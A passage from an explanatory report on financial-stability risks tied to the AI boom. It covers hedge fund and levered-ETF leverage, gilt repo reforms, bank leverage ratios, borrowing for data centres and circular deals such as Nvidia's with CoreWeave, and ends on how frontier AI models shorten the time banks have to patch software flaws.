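This is only partly reassuring. After such a gain, a 10% fall would force the fund to sell 78 instead of 60, while the market would be only a tenth larger. Forced selling can grow faster than the market that has to absorb it, even if no fund increases its leverage.

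The concentration in chip makers is a more direct concern, because funds with the same holdings would try to sell them at the same time. Early buyers of chip shares also had large gains to protect.

### Loans, derivatives and losses for banks

A prime broker can provide leverage through a *margin loan*, in which it lends the fund cash to buy shares and holds those shares as security.

A fund can also use a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. In a *total return swap* on 300 of shares, the bank pays the fund any rise in their price, and the fund pays the bank any fall, plus interest. The fund might hand over 100 as security. It never owns the shares, though the bank usually buys them to cover what it would owe if the price rose. Bankers call this *synthetic* leverage.

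A 10% fall costs the fund 30 in either case. The swap is harder for outsiders to notice because it does not appear as a loan and the fund does not appear as a shareholder. Bailey reported that UK banks had increased their margin lending and synthetic leverage to hedge funds.

The fund's own money absorbs the first losses. In the example, the shares would have to fall by a third before they were worth less than the debt. A 45% fall, as in the Bank's crash scenario, would leave 165 of shares against 200 of debt, and the broker would lose 35 if the fund could not pay. Brokers try to prevent this with *margin calls*, demands for more security as prices fall, and they sell the fund's shares if it does not provide the security. This works well when prices fall gradually but badly when several brokers hold the same shares and all try to sell at once.

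Something like this happened in March 2021 to Archegos Capital Management, an American firm that invested one man's fortune. It used swaps with several banks to build huge positions in a few companies, and none of the banks knew how much it owed the others. When it could not meet its margin calls, the banks lost more than $10 billion, about $5.5 billion of it at Credit Suisse. The wider financial system withstood the losses, but they weakened Credit Suisse, which needed a rescue two years later.

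UK banks have increased their lending, but how much they could lose also depends on how much collateral they hold and how quickly they could sell it.

### Funds that must trade every day

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A *levered* ETF is designed to return a multiple of an index's daily return, such as twice that return. The money in levered ETFs had grown considerably in the months before July, particularly in those holding AI shares, and the Bank of England understood that private investors were the main holders of these funds.

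To keep its promise, a levered ETF must reset its leverage each day. Call its assets A, its multiple L and the index's return that day r. The fund starts the day with L × A of shares. By the close, the shares are worth L × A × (1 + r) and the fund's assets are A × (1 + L × r). For the next day it needs L times its new assets, so it must trade the difference:

amount to buy = L(L − 1) × r × A

When share prices fall, the fund sells. A fund with assets of 100 and a multiple of two holds 200 of shares. After a 5% fall, the shares are worth 190 and the fund has 90 of assets. To keep the same multiple, it should now hold only 180 of shares, so it must sell 10. With a multiple of three, it would have to sell 30.

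The formula also gives the hedge fund's sale of 60 in the earlier example. But a hedge fund may be able to wait, raise cash or accept higher leverage for a while, whereas the ETF must sell to deliver the return it promises. *Inverse* ETFs, which promise the opposite of the index's return, also add to the selling. Their L is −1, so L(L − 1) is 2, the same as for a fund at twice leverage.

The Bank of England estimated the size of levered equity ETFs in the United States at around $200 billion, compared with around $15 trillion for unlevered ones. A 5% fall in the market would make the levered funds sell $20 billion of shares in a day if they all aimed for twice the market's daily return, or $60 billion if they all aimed for three times. Investors trade several hundred billion dollars of American shares on an ordinary day, so sales of $20 billion would make a fall worse without overwhelming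 the market as a whole.

Leveraged funds could do more damage in a few popular shares. If funds at twice leverage have $50 billion of assets tied to chip makers, and chip makers' shares fall by 10% in a day, the funds must sell $10 billion of those shares, mostly near the end of trading. Other traders who expect these sales may sell first.

New money can offset this selling. If investors put 5 into the fund that started with 100 of assets after the 5% fall, it needs 190 of shares, which it already holds, so it does not have to sell. Private investors have often bought after falls, so the formula may overstate the selling on many days. It would understate the selling on a day when frightened investors took their money out.

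Levered ETFs are too small to cause a market-wide crash by themselves, but they can worsen a one-day fall in AI shares. They also buy when prices rise, which may have helped push AI shares up.

### The sell-off of summer 2024

The Bank of England compared these conditions with those before the sell-off of summer 2024. On 31 July that year the Bank of Japan raised its interest rate, and two days later a weak US jobs report prompted fears of a recession. Investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy assets elsewhere hurried to repay as the yen rose. On 5 August Japan's Nikkei 225 index fell by 12.4%, its worst day since 1987, and the S&P 500 fell by 3%.

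A small rise in Japanese interest rates and one poor jobs report do not seem enough to explain such a fall. The Bank judged that volatility was "substantially amplified", and the quick recovery supports that view. The Nikkei regained about 10% the next day, and the S&P 500 was back above its July closing level within about three weeks. If most of the selling had reflected worse prospects for companies, prices would probably have taken longer to recover.

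But leverage can enlarge a fall in share prices without threatening financial stability. In 2024 no large bank failed, and companies could still borrow. The fear of recession faded within days, and buyers returned. The risk may be greater in 2026 because hedge funds have borrowed more and a disappointment over AI might last. If AI companies' earnings were permanently lower than investors had assumed, buyers would have less reason to return at the old prices, and forced sellers might have to accept much lower ones.

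### How losses on shares could reach government bonds

A fund that needs cash after losing heavily on shares may sell government bonds, which are often the easiest assets to sell. According to the Bank's transaction and survey data, many hedge funds trade both shares and UK government bonds.

Hedge funds often buy gilts with a *repo*, a short-term loan secured on bonds. The *haircut* is the amount by which the bonds' value exceeds the loan. With a 2% haircut, a fund can borrow £98 million against £100 million of gilts. With no haircut, it can borrow the full £100 million and needs no money of its own.

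Funds borrow so much because many of their trades earn very little per pound. In the *cash-futures basis trade*, for example, a fund buys gilts and sells futures, which are contracts to deliver gilts later at a price fixed today. It earns the small gap between the two prices. In late 2025 a few funds accounted for more than 90% of hedge funds' net gilt repo borrowing, according to Finadium's *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo, flags future leverage ratio changes*.

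Hedge funds had bet on lower short-term interest rates, and they sold gilts when the energy shock from the war in the Middle East made higher rates more likely. Their net borrowing in gilt repo, which was £100 billion in December 2025, had fallen by around 40% by mid-April 2026, mostly in the five weeks after the war began. The sales made some moves in gilt yields larger, but the market kept working. Asset managers, insurers and pension funds bought what the hedge funds sold, and money market funds, in which companies and investors keep spare cash, lent record amounts.

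The Bank of England contrasted this with autumn 2022, when *liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to match their future payments, had to sell gilts so fast that the Bank stepped in to buy. Insurers' and pension funds' net sales before the Bank acted were only about half as large as the hedge funds' sales in 2026, or 80% as large when measured by sensitivity to interest rates, but they took place in a single week rather than a month. Margin calls on interest rate derivatives came to about £13 billion in the 2022 episode, compared with £0.4 billion between 27 February and 9 March 2026.

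Events in the spring of 2026 are good evidence that the gilt market can absorb large sales when they are gradual and cash is plentiful. They provide little evidence of how it would cope with a crash in AI shares, because share prices dipped only briefly and hedge funds did not face large losses on both shares and bonds. Cash might also become scarce in a crash. When the Bank asked banks and funds in an earlier exercise how they would act in a severe shock, banks said they would lend for shorter periods, demand larger haircuts and choose borrowers more carefully. By late June hedge funds' net borrowing was back to about £85 billion.

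In September and October, hedge funds lost money on concentrated holdings of French government bonds, and some then cut their positions elsewhere, including in gilt repo, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*. This is the kind of spillover between markets that the Bank of England feared, although it began with bonds instead of shares. The effects on gilts were small, and the Bank found in November that the gilt and gilt repo markets had functioned well.

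Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in October that the chance of trouble spreading "is higher than it was", according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bank of England's Breeden Warned Hedge Funds' Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026). She named bond markets as the source of the shocks, but a shock that began there could still reach AI shares, because funds that need cash after losses in one market can sell assets in the other.

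### The dispute over banks' leverage ratios

Norman (2026), in *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*, contrasted the Bank's July warnings with its plan, published the same day, to loosen capital rules such as the leverage ratio.

A bank's *leverage ratio* is its capital as a percentage of its total exposures, regardless of how risky those exposures are. A higher ratio means a safer bank. Under other capital rules, banks need more capital for riskier loans and very little for loans secured on gilts. The leverage ratio therefore strongly influences how much banks lend in the gilt repo market.

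The Bank of England's record of the June meeting sets out the changes:

| Part of the requirement | Existing rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3.25% of exposures | 3% |
| Buffer for systemically important banks | 35% of their risk-based buffer | 50% |
| Countercyclical buffer | 35% of the risk-based buffer | Removed |
| General buffer, which the FPC could raise or cut to zero | None | 0.25% |

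Large banks' capital requirements would fall by about 0.2 percentage points in aggregate, taking into account the level they must stay above in stress tests. They would need £2 billion less capital for every £1 trillion of exposures. If the requirement were 4%, that £2 billion would support another £50 billion of lending.

The FPC's main argument was that it had tightened the leverage ratio requirement by accident. In 2019 it raised the normal level of the risk-based countercyclical buffer from 1% to 2%. Regulators lowered other risk-based requirements to compensate, but did not adjust the leverage ratio requirement. For a bank with loans only in Britain, the higher buffer therefore added 0.35 percentage points to that requirement.

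The relief would differ greatly between banks. Leaving aside stress tests, the requirement for a bank that lends only in Britain and has a risk-based systemic buffer of 1% would fall from 4.3% to 3.75%. For a bank that mostly serves financial markets abroad, with a systemic buffer of 1.5% and a countercyclical rate of 0.5%, it would rise from 3.95% to 4%.

Some members of the FPC feared that the change would cause an unwanted increase in market leverage and make core British markets less resilient. Most thought this effect would be fairly small, that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and that other tools, such as gilt repo reform, were better suited to the problem. Some believed that certain firms important to those markets would probably need extra measures. The FPC agreed to examine the issue before its next quarterly meeting, ahead of a consultation.

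The example of the two banks supports the majority, because the largest relief goes to domestic lenders. But some large British banks lend both domestically and to hedge funds, and they could use the freed capital for either. At least two banks, NatWest and HSBC, had little headroom above their leverage requirements in September, when it hit record lows (Mok, 2026, *NatWest, HSBC leverage headrooms hit record lows*).

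Lower requirements might also help in a crisis by giving banks more room to buy gilts when others are selling. But an industry panel doubted this and called for other steps to support the market, according to *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation* (Alexander, 2026).

On 26 November the Bank of England said its capital review was complete. Its Financial Policy Committee kept its benchmark for the system's overall capital at 13% of risk-weighted assets, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The committee also backed proposals to lower requirements for the largest domestically focused lenders. The Bank estimated that its wider reforms could let banks lend another £175 billion, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026).

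### Haircuts and clearing

To address hedge fund leverage more directly, the Bank is considering minimum haircuts for gilt repo trades that do not go through a clearing house. Hedgeweek reported that large hedge funds, pension funds and LDI funds had a disproportionate share of repo loans with no haircut, and that several smaller banks applied no haircut to any of their gilt repo loans. Some dealers offered generous terms without adequate safeguards. Dealers' net lending to the main kinds of non-bank institutions had risen from £100 billion in 2023 to £200 billion.

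A 2% haircut on £85 billion of borrowing would require hedge funds to put up about £1.7 billion of their own money. That is a small sum for the industry, but it would make low-margin trades less profitable and cap leverage. It would also reduce the shock if lenders became nervous, because funds would already have put up that money and would not have to find it during a crisis.

Minimum haircuts can be too crude if they apply to each trade separately, because a fund's positions may largely cancel out. A senior Bank official promised in June to calculate any minimum across a fund's whole portfolio, according to *We won't copy UST clearing mandate wholesale in UK* (Pielichata, 2026).

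The other proposal is more *central clearing*, in which a clearing house stands between borrower and lender and guarantees the trade. Suppose a bank borrows £100 million from a money market fund and lends it to a hedge fund. If it does both trades through the same clearing house, it can often offset one against the other, so the loan has little effect on its leverage ratio. The Bank estimated that more clearing could free as much as £19 billion of capacity in normal times and £24 billion under stress. That is useful but small compared with the £200 billion that dealers already lend.

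Clearing houses also make margin calls, which can drain cash from markets when it is already scarce. In the panic of March 2020, British clearing houses raised the collateral they required at the start of trades by around 31%, to £58 billion. Their average daily calls to cover price changes were five times as high as in the previous two months.

Hedge funds have warned that the reforms could backfire, as Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund industry warns BoE repo reforms could increase market stress* reported in October. Jillien Flores of the Managed Funds Association, an industry group, supported wider access to *voluntary* clearing. She argued that hedge funds help others trade bonds and that reforms should keep a wide range of investors in the market. The events of spring 2026 partly support her, because some hedge funds bought gilts while others sold. But an investor that helps steady the market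 in calm times may have to stop when its lenders want their money back, which is the case for making its borrowing safer.

The United States will require clearing for repo trades in its government bonds from June 2027. The Bank of England had not chosen its own rules by December 2026. Matt Roberts-Sklar, a Bank official, said in a speech published on 30 November that the Bank would set out a preferred package in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market*.

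Both proposals concern borrowing against gilts. They would make trouble in shares less likely to spread to government bonds, but they would not limit the margin loans and swaps that hedge funds use to buy AI shares.

The Bank also has an emergency facility, open for applications since January 2025, that can lend cash against gilts to insurers, pension funds and LDI funds. Hedge funds cannot use it, but it could help them indirectly by reducing other investors' need to sell.

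### What the Bank cannot see

The Bank knows more about gilt repo than about borrowing to buy shares. It has data on individual gilt repo trades, so it can follow hedge funds' net borrowing over time. For prime brokerage and levered ETFs, the July report drew more on information from supervisors and market contacts. That information is enough to identify a trend, but not to calculate how much each fund would have to sell after a given fall in prices.

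To do that, the Bank would need to add up a fund's loans and derivatives across brokers, markets and countries. Even the worldwide totals are old or imprecise. The July report used estimates for 2022, which put the debt of non-bank financial firms at about $48 trillion and the face value of their privately negotiated derivatives at almost $90 trillion. Face value greatly overstates possible losses, because many contracts offset one another.

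Many of the funds are based offshore. Bank of England staff used banks' own estimates of the chance that borrowers would default, and found that offshore hedge funds were riskier than other non-bank firms active in British markets. The riskiest had become riskier over time, particularly those linked to the Cayman Islands. The Bank wants closer cooperation with foreign authorities to monitor these funds.

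The Bank and the FCA have set up a taskforce to make the trading data they collect more consistent. They are also working to improve reporting by fund managers and to find ways for funds to tell their lenders more about their positions. A prime broker knows what it has lent to a fund but may not know what the fund owes elsewhere, so it can mistake a heavily indebted borrower for a safe one, as the banks that dealt with Archegos did.

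## Debt raised to build data centres

AI companies and the hedge funds that own their shares have begun to borrow heavily. Until 2025 the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres with cash from their other businesses. Since then they have also sold bonds, taken loans from private funds and rented data centres that other companies borrowed money to build. In July the Bank of England judged that AI companies' modest debts at the start of 2026 had helped to contain the immediate risk, but that the risk was now growing rapidly.

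### Why the companies began to borrow

*All chips in!*, a 2025 Bank of England article, pointed out that the hyperscalers could pay for most of their AI infrastructure themselves. They had large *free cash flows*, meaning that their advertising, software and cloud businesses brought in far more cash than the companies spent on investment. Later that year, the cost of AI infrastructure grew beyond what the companies' own cash could cover. In its December 2025 report, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that this infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half of that to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

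Forecasts of the cost then rose quickly. In December 2025 the analyst consensus compiled by Bloomberg was that the hyperscalers would invest less than $600 billion in 2028. Seven months later the forecast for that year was over $1 trillion.

The companies could have raised all the extra money by selling shares, but debt suited them better while it was cheap. They can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits, and their existing shareholders don't have to share future gains with new ones.

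### Why losses on debt spread

A data centre that costs $1 billion to build might turn out to be worth only $600 million because customers pay less for computing than the owner expected. If shareholders put up all the money, they lose $400 million, but the company has no debt to default on. If they put up $200 million and the company borrowed the rest, the shareholders lose their $200 million and the lenders lose another $200 million.

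Some of those lenders owe money themselves. Life insurers owe their customers pensions, and many private lending funds have borrowed from banks. A loss can force them to sell other assets or lend less. Borrowers also have to repay debt on fixed dates, so a company can default in a bad year even if its business would have recovered the next year.

The Bank worried that large losses on AI debt would make lenders around the world more cautious, even towards British companies with no connection to AI.

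### How much they have borrowed

Rating agencies divide bonds into *investment-grade*, from borrowers they consider fairly safe, and *high-yield*, from riskier borrowers that pay more interest. The Bank of England reported in July that the five hyperscalers accounted for only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt at the end of 2025. But they accounted for more than 15% of the debt issued between January and early May 2026. If that continued, their share of outstanding debt would rise towards 15% as older bonds matured.

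Riskier AI companies were increasing their borrowing even faster. By the time of the July report, they had issued 41% of new US high-yield bonds in 2026, excluding bonds that refinanced old ones. At the end of 2025, their debt made up 1% of JP Morgan's index of such bonds.

AI companies also turned to private credit. The OECD estimated that "the share of private credit financing AI investment" rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The phrase probably means private lenders' share of AI funding, though it could mean AI's share of private lending.

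Totals for 2026 differ widely, partly because some are forecasts and partly because they count different things. One set comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose November stability report was its first to examine data-centre borrowing closely, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Another comes from Bloomberg, whose data Dong (董) relayed for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*.

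| What it covers | Amount | Measured or forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds, first half of 2026 | More than in all of 2025 | Measured | Bailey |
| Bonds of cloud companies and data-centre developers, 2026 to late October | Almost $368 billion | Measured | Dong |
| Debt for advanced computing, 2026 to October | Over $680 billion | Measured by the Federal Reserve | Lichtenberg |
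| Hyperscalers' bonds, all of 2026 | Over $305 billion | Forecast by the Bank of England in November | Morningstar |
| Hyperscalers' investment-grade bonds, all of 2026 | $240 billion | Forecast by Barclays | Bank of England |
| Funding for AI chips over five years | Over $2 trillion | Forecast by JP Morgan | Bank of England |
| Debt's share of outside funding for data centres, 2026–28 | More than half | Forecast by Morgan Stanley | Bank of England |

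The Federal Reserve's total includes bonds sold only to large institutions but leaves out some private placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). It is still the largest figure for 2026 in the table.

The percentages are also not directly comparable. In November the Bank said the hyperscalers accounted for about 8% of investment-grade corporate issuance. Its July report gave a figure of 15%, but for the US market alone. The Federal Reserve's figure was about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023, but it excludes bonds issued by banks and other financial companies and includes all investment-grade borrowing for advanced computing.

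Barclays, JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley earn fees from selling this kind of debt, so they gain if investors believe that the market will be large and sound. Even so, Barclays' estimate seems to have been too low. The Bank of England's November forecast was about a quarter higher, although part of the gap may come from SpaceX, which the Bank had by then added to its list of hyperscalers (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The conflict of interest is a better reason to doubt the three banks' reassurances about safety than to doubt their estimates of volume.

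### Falling free cash flow

The hyperscalers' free cash flow was falling in July, and analysts expected it to keep falling. For example, a company whose business generates $100 billion in cash a year and which plans to invest $130 billion a year has to raise $30 billion a year from outside, and also replace old loans as they come due. The Bank of England concluded that the hyperscalers increasingly depended on being able to borrow on easy terms in the future.

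If lenders refused to lend, a hyperscaler could avoid bankruptcy by cutting its investment to $100 billion, which it could fund without borrowing. The cut would hurt the companies that sell it chips and buildings more than it would hurt its lenders. But a hyperscaler can only cut spending it hasn't already committed to, and the hyperscalers have signed many long contracts.

### Vehicles, leases and guarantees

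Many of these contracts support debt that does not appear on a hyperscaler's balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. A developer or an investment fund sets up a *special purpose vehicle*, a company that exists only to own a particular data centre.
2. A hyperscaler agrees to rent the data centre, and may also guarantee part of its value.
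3. The vehicle uses these promises to borrow most of the construction cost.
4. Once the data centre opens, the rent pays the interest and gradually repays the lenders.

The vehicle owes the money, but the lenders are relying on the hyperscaler.

Meta announced a large deal of this kind in October 2025, for a campus in Louisiana costing about $27 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the joint venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend it, while the bonds that paid for the campus run to 2049. To reassure lenders, Meta promised a capped payment if it leaves within the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value.

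Meta can leave the lease early if its plans change, and its accounts show less debt than if it had borrowed the money itself. The lenders receive more interest than they would on Meta's own bonds, but they depend on the exact terms of the lease and guarantee. The Bank of England made this point about such debt generally, and added that these structures can put more debt on each data centre and make it harder to tell who would bear a loss.

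The Federal Reserve examined seven companies, including Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle, and found that they had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, Lichtenberg reported. It also found another $2 trillion or more of guarantees and *take-or-pay* contracts, under which a customer must pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The companies' ordinary debt was smaller, and Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expected it to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026.

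In November, the Bank of England published its own estimate of potential hyperscaler exposure, which was just over $4 trillion. The estimate covers debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

These totals show how much the companies might have to pay even if demand for AI fell short of their expectations, and that they could not quickly cut their spending back to what their businesses earn. They are not forecasts of losses. A promise to pay rent of $10 million a year for 15 years adds $150 million to the Federal Reserve's total, but at an interest rate of 5% it is worth only about $104 million today, and the company gets the use of a building in return. Companies pay out on guarantees only if something goes wrong.

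High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of this debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, developers, financing vehicles, private credit funds and electricity suppliers. Much of this exposure is probably safe, since it includes some of the world's most profitable companies. The ECB judged that euro area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI asset prices, but that losses could reach them through funds and other non-banks.

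Barr argued that the lack of transparency could make a sell-off worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". An investor who can't tell which insurer holds bad data-centre debt may avoid all insurers for a while.

### How a circular deal works

Nvidia's dealings with its customer CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing, show how money moves in circular financing:

1. In April 2023 Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave, which fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips.
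2. In August 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion from private lenders, with Nvidia chips as security, and used the money to expand. Much of what it spent went back to Nvidia as payment for more chips.
3. CoreWeave rented the computing to customers, one of which was Nvidia itself.
4. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any computing that CoreWeave could not sell to others until April 2032. The initial order was worth $6.3 billion.
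5. In January 2026 Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares.

Nvidia was therefore CoreWeave's supplier, shareholder and customer. Its support made CoreWeave a safer borrower, and the loans let CoreWeave buy more chips.

Nvidia's first investment in CoreWeave was tiny compared with the loans, and Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so the deal does not mean that CoreWeave's business was a sham. But Microsoft is also a hyperscaler, which means most of CoreWeave's revenue that year came from within the AI industry.

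Such support has become common. Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that their customers have pledged to lenders and buy shares in those customers, according to Fan's summary of the Federal Reserve's report. The Federal Reserve concluded that these companies could be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets show.

Suppose a chip maker invests 10 in a customer, which borrows 90 and buys chips for 100. The chip maker also guarantees that the chips will still be worth 40 in three years. If all goes well, the chip maker has gained a sale of 100 for an outlay of 10. If demand for AI collapses and the chips are worth only 15, it may lose its investment of 10 and owe the lenders 25, at a time when it is receiving few new orders. The lenders are protected by both the chips and the guarantee, but the same collapse in demand weakens both.

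The value of a guarantee also depends on whether the company that gave it can pay. This is one reason the report that Nvidia would file its accounts late matters to lenders as well as shareholders.

### Loans that outlast the chips

A *maturity mismatch* arises when a company uses long-term debt to pay for something that wears out before the debt is repaid. For example, a company might borrow $150 million for 15 years and repay $10 million a year. It spends $50 million on a building and $100 million on chips that last five years. When the chips wear out, it still owes $100 million, and only the building is still usable. The company needs new chips to stay in business, and if it borrows another $100 million to buy them, it will owe $200 million.

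Companies repay many real loans more slowly. With equal annual payments, as on a mortgage, and 7% interest, the company would still owe about 77% of the amount borrowed after five years. With an ordinary bond, which it repays all at once at the end, it would still owe the full amount.

A five-year loan for the chips would solve the problem, but the company would have to repay $20 million a year on the chips alone, compared with $10 million a year on everything under the 15-year loan. The Bank of England also noted that most credit investors prefer longer loans, which may make it difficult to raise enough money for chips.

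By July most of the debt had paid for buildings and facilities, and its terms were often longer than ten years. Buildings reduce the mismatch because they outlast several generations of chips, but they can become outdated if they cannot supply the power and cooling that new chips need. The mismatch may grow now that the companies need more money for the chips themselves.

The Bank described the evidence on how quickly chips lose value as mixed. Computing power was scarce, and customers were still paying for older chips, which suggests that chips can earn money for longer than sceptics expect. However, each new generation does more work for the same electricity, and if computing power became plentiful, companies might find old chips too expensive to run.

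Even the hyperscalers disagree about how many years to spread the cost of servers over. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of change in AI. In the same month, Meta lengthened the period for some of its servers to five and a half years. These are accounting estimates for many kinds of equipment, so neither shows how long an AI chip lasts, but the choice of period has a large effect on reported profits. Chips costing $100 billion reduce annual profit by about $17 billion if the owner spreads the cost over six years, and by about $33 billion over three.

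The contracts determine who bears the risk. If a hyperscaler has agreed to rent a data centre for 15 years, it has to keep paying even if the chips become obsolete. If it can leave after five years, the vehicle and its lenders may bear the loss.

### Whether AI companies crowd out other borrowers

*Crowding out* happens when one group borrows so much that others have to pay more to borrow or cannot borrow at all. In July the Bank of England found little evidence that the hyperscalers' huge debt issuance was crowding out other borrowers. Credit spreads were low by historical standards, and investment-grade companies had issued about as much debt in pounds and euros as in previous years.

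Borrowing by others in the following months supports the same conclusion. Dong reported that worldwide bond sales by companies, financial institutions and governments had reached $6.61 trillion by late October, 15% more than a year earlier and already a record for a full year. Sales by cloud companies and data-centre developers had grown more than sixfold but accounted for only about a third of the increase. By these figures, all other borrowers raised roughly 10% more than the year before.

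The total probably leaves out most of the bonds that governments sell at auction. Amazon ranked fourth among the world's bond issuers in the same data, ahead of Britain and France, but the Bank had found in July that all five hyperscalers together were issuing only about as much as the British government. The figures are therefore more reliable for companies than for governments.

The evidence from prices is less clear. According to Fan, the Federal Reserve found in November that spreads on investment-grade bonds had changed little since its previous report and that high-yield spreads had widened slightly. Both were still below their long-run medians. But if AI companies' demand for funding pushes up interest rates for everybody, including governments, companies pay more to borrow even if their spreads stay the same.

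Crowding out through higher interest rates is harder to rule out. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, suggested in October that AI was helping to push up interest rates, and the Bank of England suggested the same in November. Neither Chua's remarks nor the Bank's summary included an estimate of the effect's size. The July finding therefore still looks right about access to credit, but the effect on the general cost of credit remains unknown.

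### The case for reassurance

Most hyperscalers are unusually safe borrowers. In July most had credit ratings of AA- or better, close to the top of the scale, and low debts for their size. Investors had bought their bonds eagerly. Oracle was the main exception, with a rating several steps lower.

AI companies were also raising money from shareholders. Alphabet sold almost $85 billion of new shares in the second quarter of 2026, and the Bank expected other hyperscalers to follow. The stock market listings of SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November together raised about $156 billion. Money raised this way can replace borrowing and gives lenders more protection. But the Bank thought the companies' debts would probably keep growing, because their spending plans were growing too.

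These arguments are convincing for companies like Microsoft and Alphabet, but much weaker for the developers, vehicles and high-yield borrowers that depend on those companies. A small developer with one large tenant may look safe because the tenant is rich, but it could lose most of its income if the tenant does not renew its lease. The Bank's figure of 41% for high-yield bonds is therefore at least as worrying as the much larger sums that the hyperscalers borrow.

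### Bond markets up to December 2026

Lenders became more selective in the autumn. Dong reported that investors at first rushed to buy bonds for AI infrastructure, but that some became reluctant as the huge bond sales continued. Developers in the United States had to pay as much as 7.2% on investment-grade bonds for data-centre projects. In October investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily because they worried about its growing debts, and the effects spread through credit markets. The cost of insuring against a default by Meta or Oracle also jumped.

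Insuring debt costs more when investors see more risk or want more compensation for bearing it, but default can still be unlikely, especially for a company as profitable as Meta. Neither Morningstar's account of the Bank's November report nor Fan's account of the Federal Reserve's mentions a default by a large AI borrower. Deals had occasionally failed before the autumn. The Financial Times reported that Blue Owl declined in December 2025 to fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned to use.

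So far lenders have mostly responded by charging weaker borrowers more, which is how a healthy credit market should work. Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, told Bloomberg that the market had had some short-term difficulty absorbing the hyperscalers' new debt, but that their businesses were doing well and demand for computing was very strong.

However, some of the private funds that finance weaker companies were under strain. Fan reported that the prices of *business development companies*, American funds that lend to smaller businesses, had fallen. Investors were taking out more money than they put in, and funds were still limiting withdrawals. Such funds hold some of the riskier data-centre debt. If they have less to lend, developers may struggle to refinance their loans, even when their tenants keep paying.

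In its November report, the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said it expected AI companies to need even more money in 2027. The Bank is testing how private credit and private equity funds would behave in a severe downturn, and plans to publish the full results in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes.

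## Software flaws found faster than banks can fix them

AI can also disrupt banks without causing any losses on shares or debt. Banks depend on software, all large programs contain flaws, and in spring 2026 the best AI models began to find those flaws much faster than people could. Attackers might exploit a flaw before a bank fixes it, or the bank might rush the fix and break its own systems.

Financial firms were already worried about cyberattacks. In a Bank of England survey conducted in the first half of 2026, before the newest models appeared, 82% of respondents named a cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system, and 26% ranked cyber risk first.

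### How a bank fixes a flaw

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that somebody could misuse. An *exploit* is a tool that uses the flaw, and a *patch* is the change that removes it. Banks buy much of their software or take it from open-source projects, so they often have to wait for somebody else to write the patch. The process usually goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the supplier.
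2. The supplier writes a patch. By custom, the researcher waits, usually for 90 days, before making the vulnerability public.
3. The bank checks that the vulnerability is real and works out which of its systems and services it affects.
4. The bank decides how urgent the repair is, based on how serious the flaw is, how likely attackers are to use it and how much harm they could do.
5. A team tests the patch and then installs it in the live system.

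Banks can't fix every flaw at once, so they fix the most dangerous ones first. The ESRB noted that this worked while serious vulnerabilities were rare and people had time to deal with them.

Testing is slow because a payment system has to keep running while engineers change it, and old systems are often hard to change safely. Regulators also require banks to test and assess changes before making them. These rules keep systems stable but can delay urgent repairs, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the analysis behind its warning.

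### The collapse of time buffers

Until recently, experts usually needed days or weeks to turn a publicly known vulnerability into a working exploit, and banks could use that time to install the patch. The ESRB wrote that frontier models can now build exploits in minutes or hours, which it called a "collapse of defensive time buffers".

Suppose a bank needs ten days to test and install a patch. If attackers need 21 days to build an exploit, the bank finishes 11 days before them. If they need only one day, they have nine days to use it before the patch is installed. Halving the bank's patching time to five days would still leave attackers four days.

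Releasing a patch can help attackers, because they can see which part of the program the supplier changed. The ESRB warned that AI makes it much quicker to work back from a patch to the flaw it fixes. In some cases, a bank might have no realistic chance of installing the patch in time.

The 90-day period also protects users less than it used to. It keeps them safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, which becomes less likely as more people use AI to search the same code.

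The ESRB's argument is sound, but its evidence on speed is thin. It acknowledged that there was little data on how frontier models perform outside tests, and it took many of its claims about these models from other people's reports. An attacker with an exploit also still has to reach the vulnerable system, and a bank can sometimes block access to it or turn off the affected feature until the patch is ready. So having less time to patch matters most for internet-connected systems that the bank can't turn off.

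### Mythos, GPT-5.5 and the flood of reported flaws

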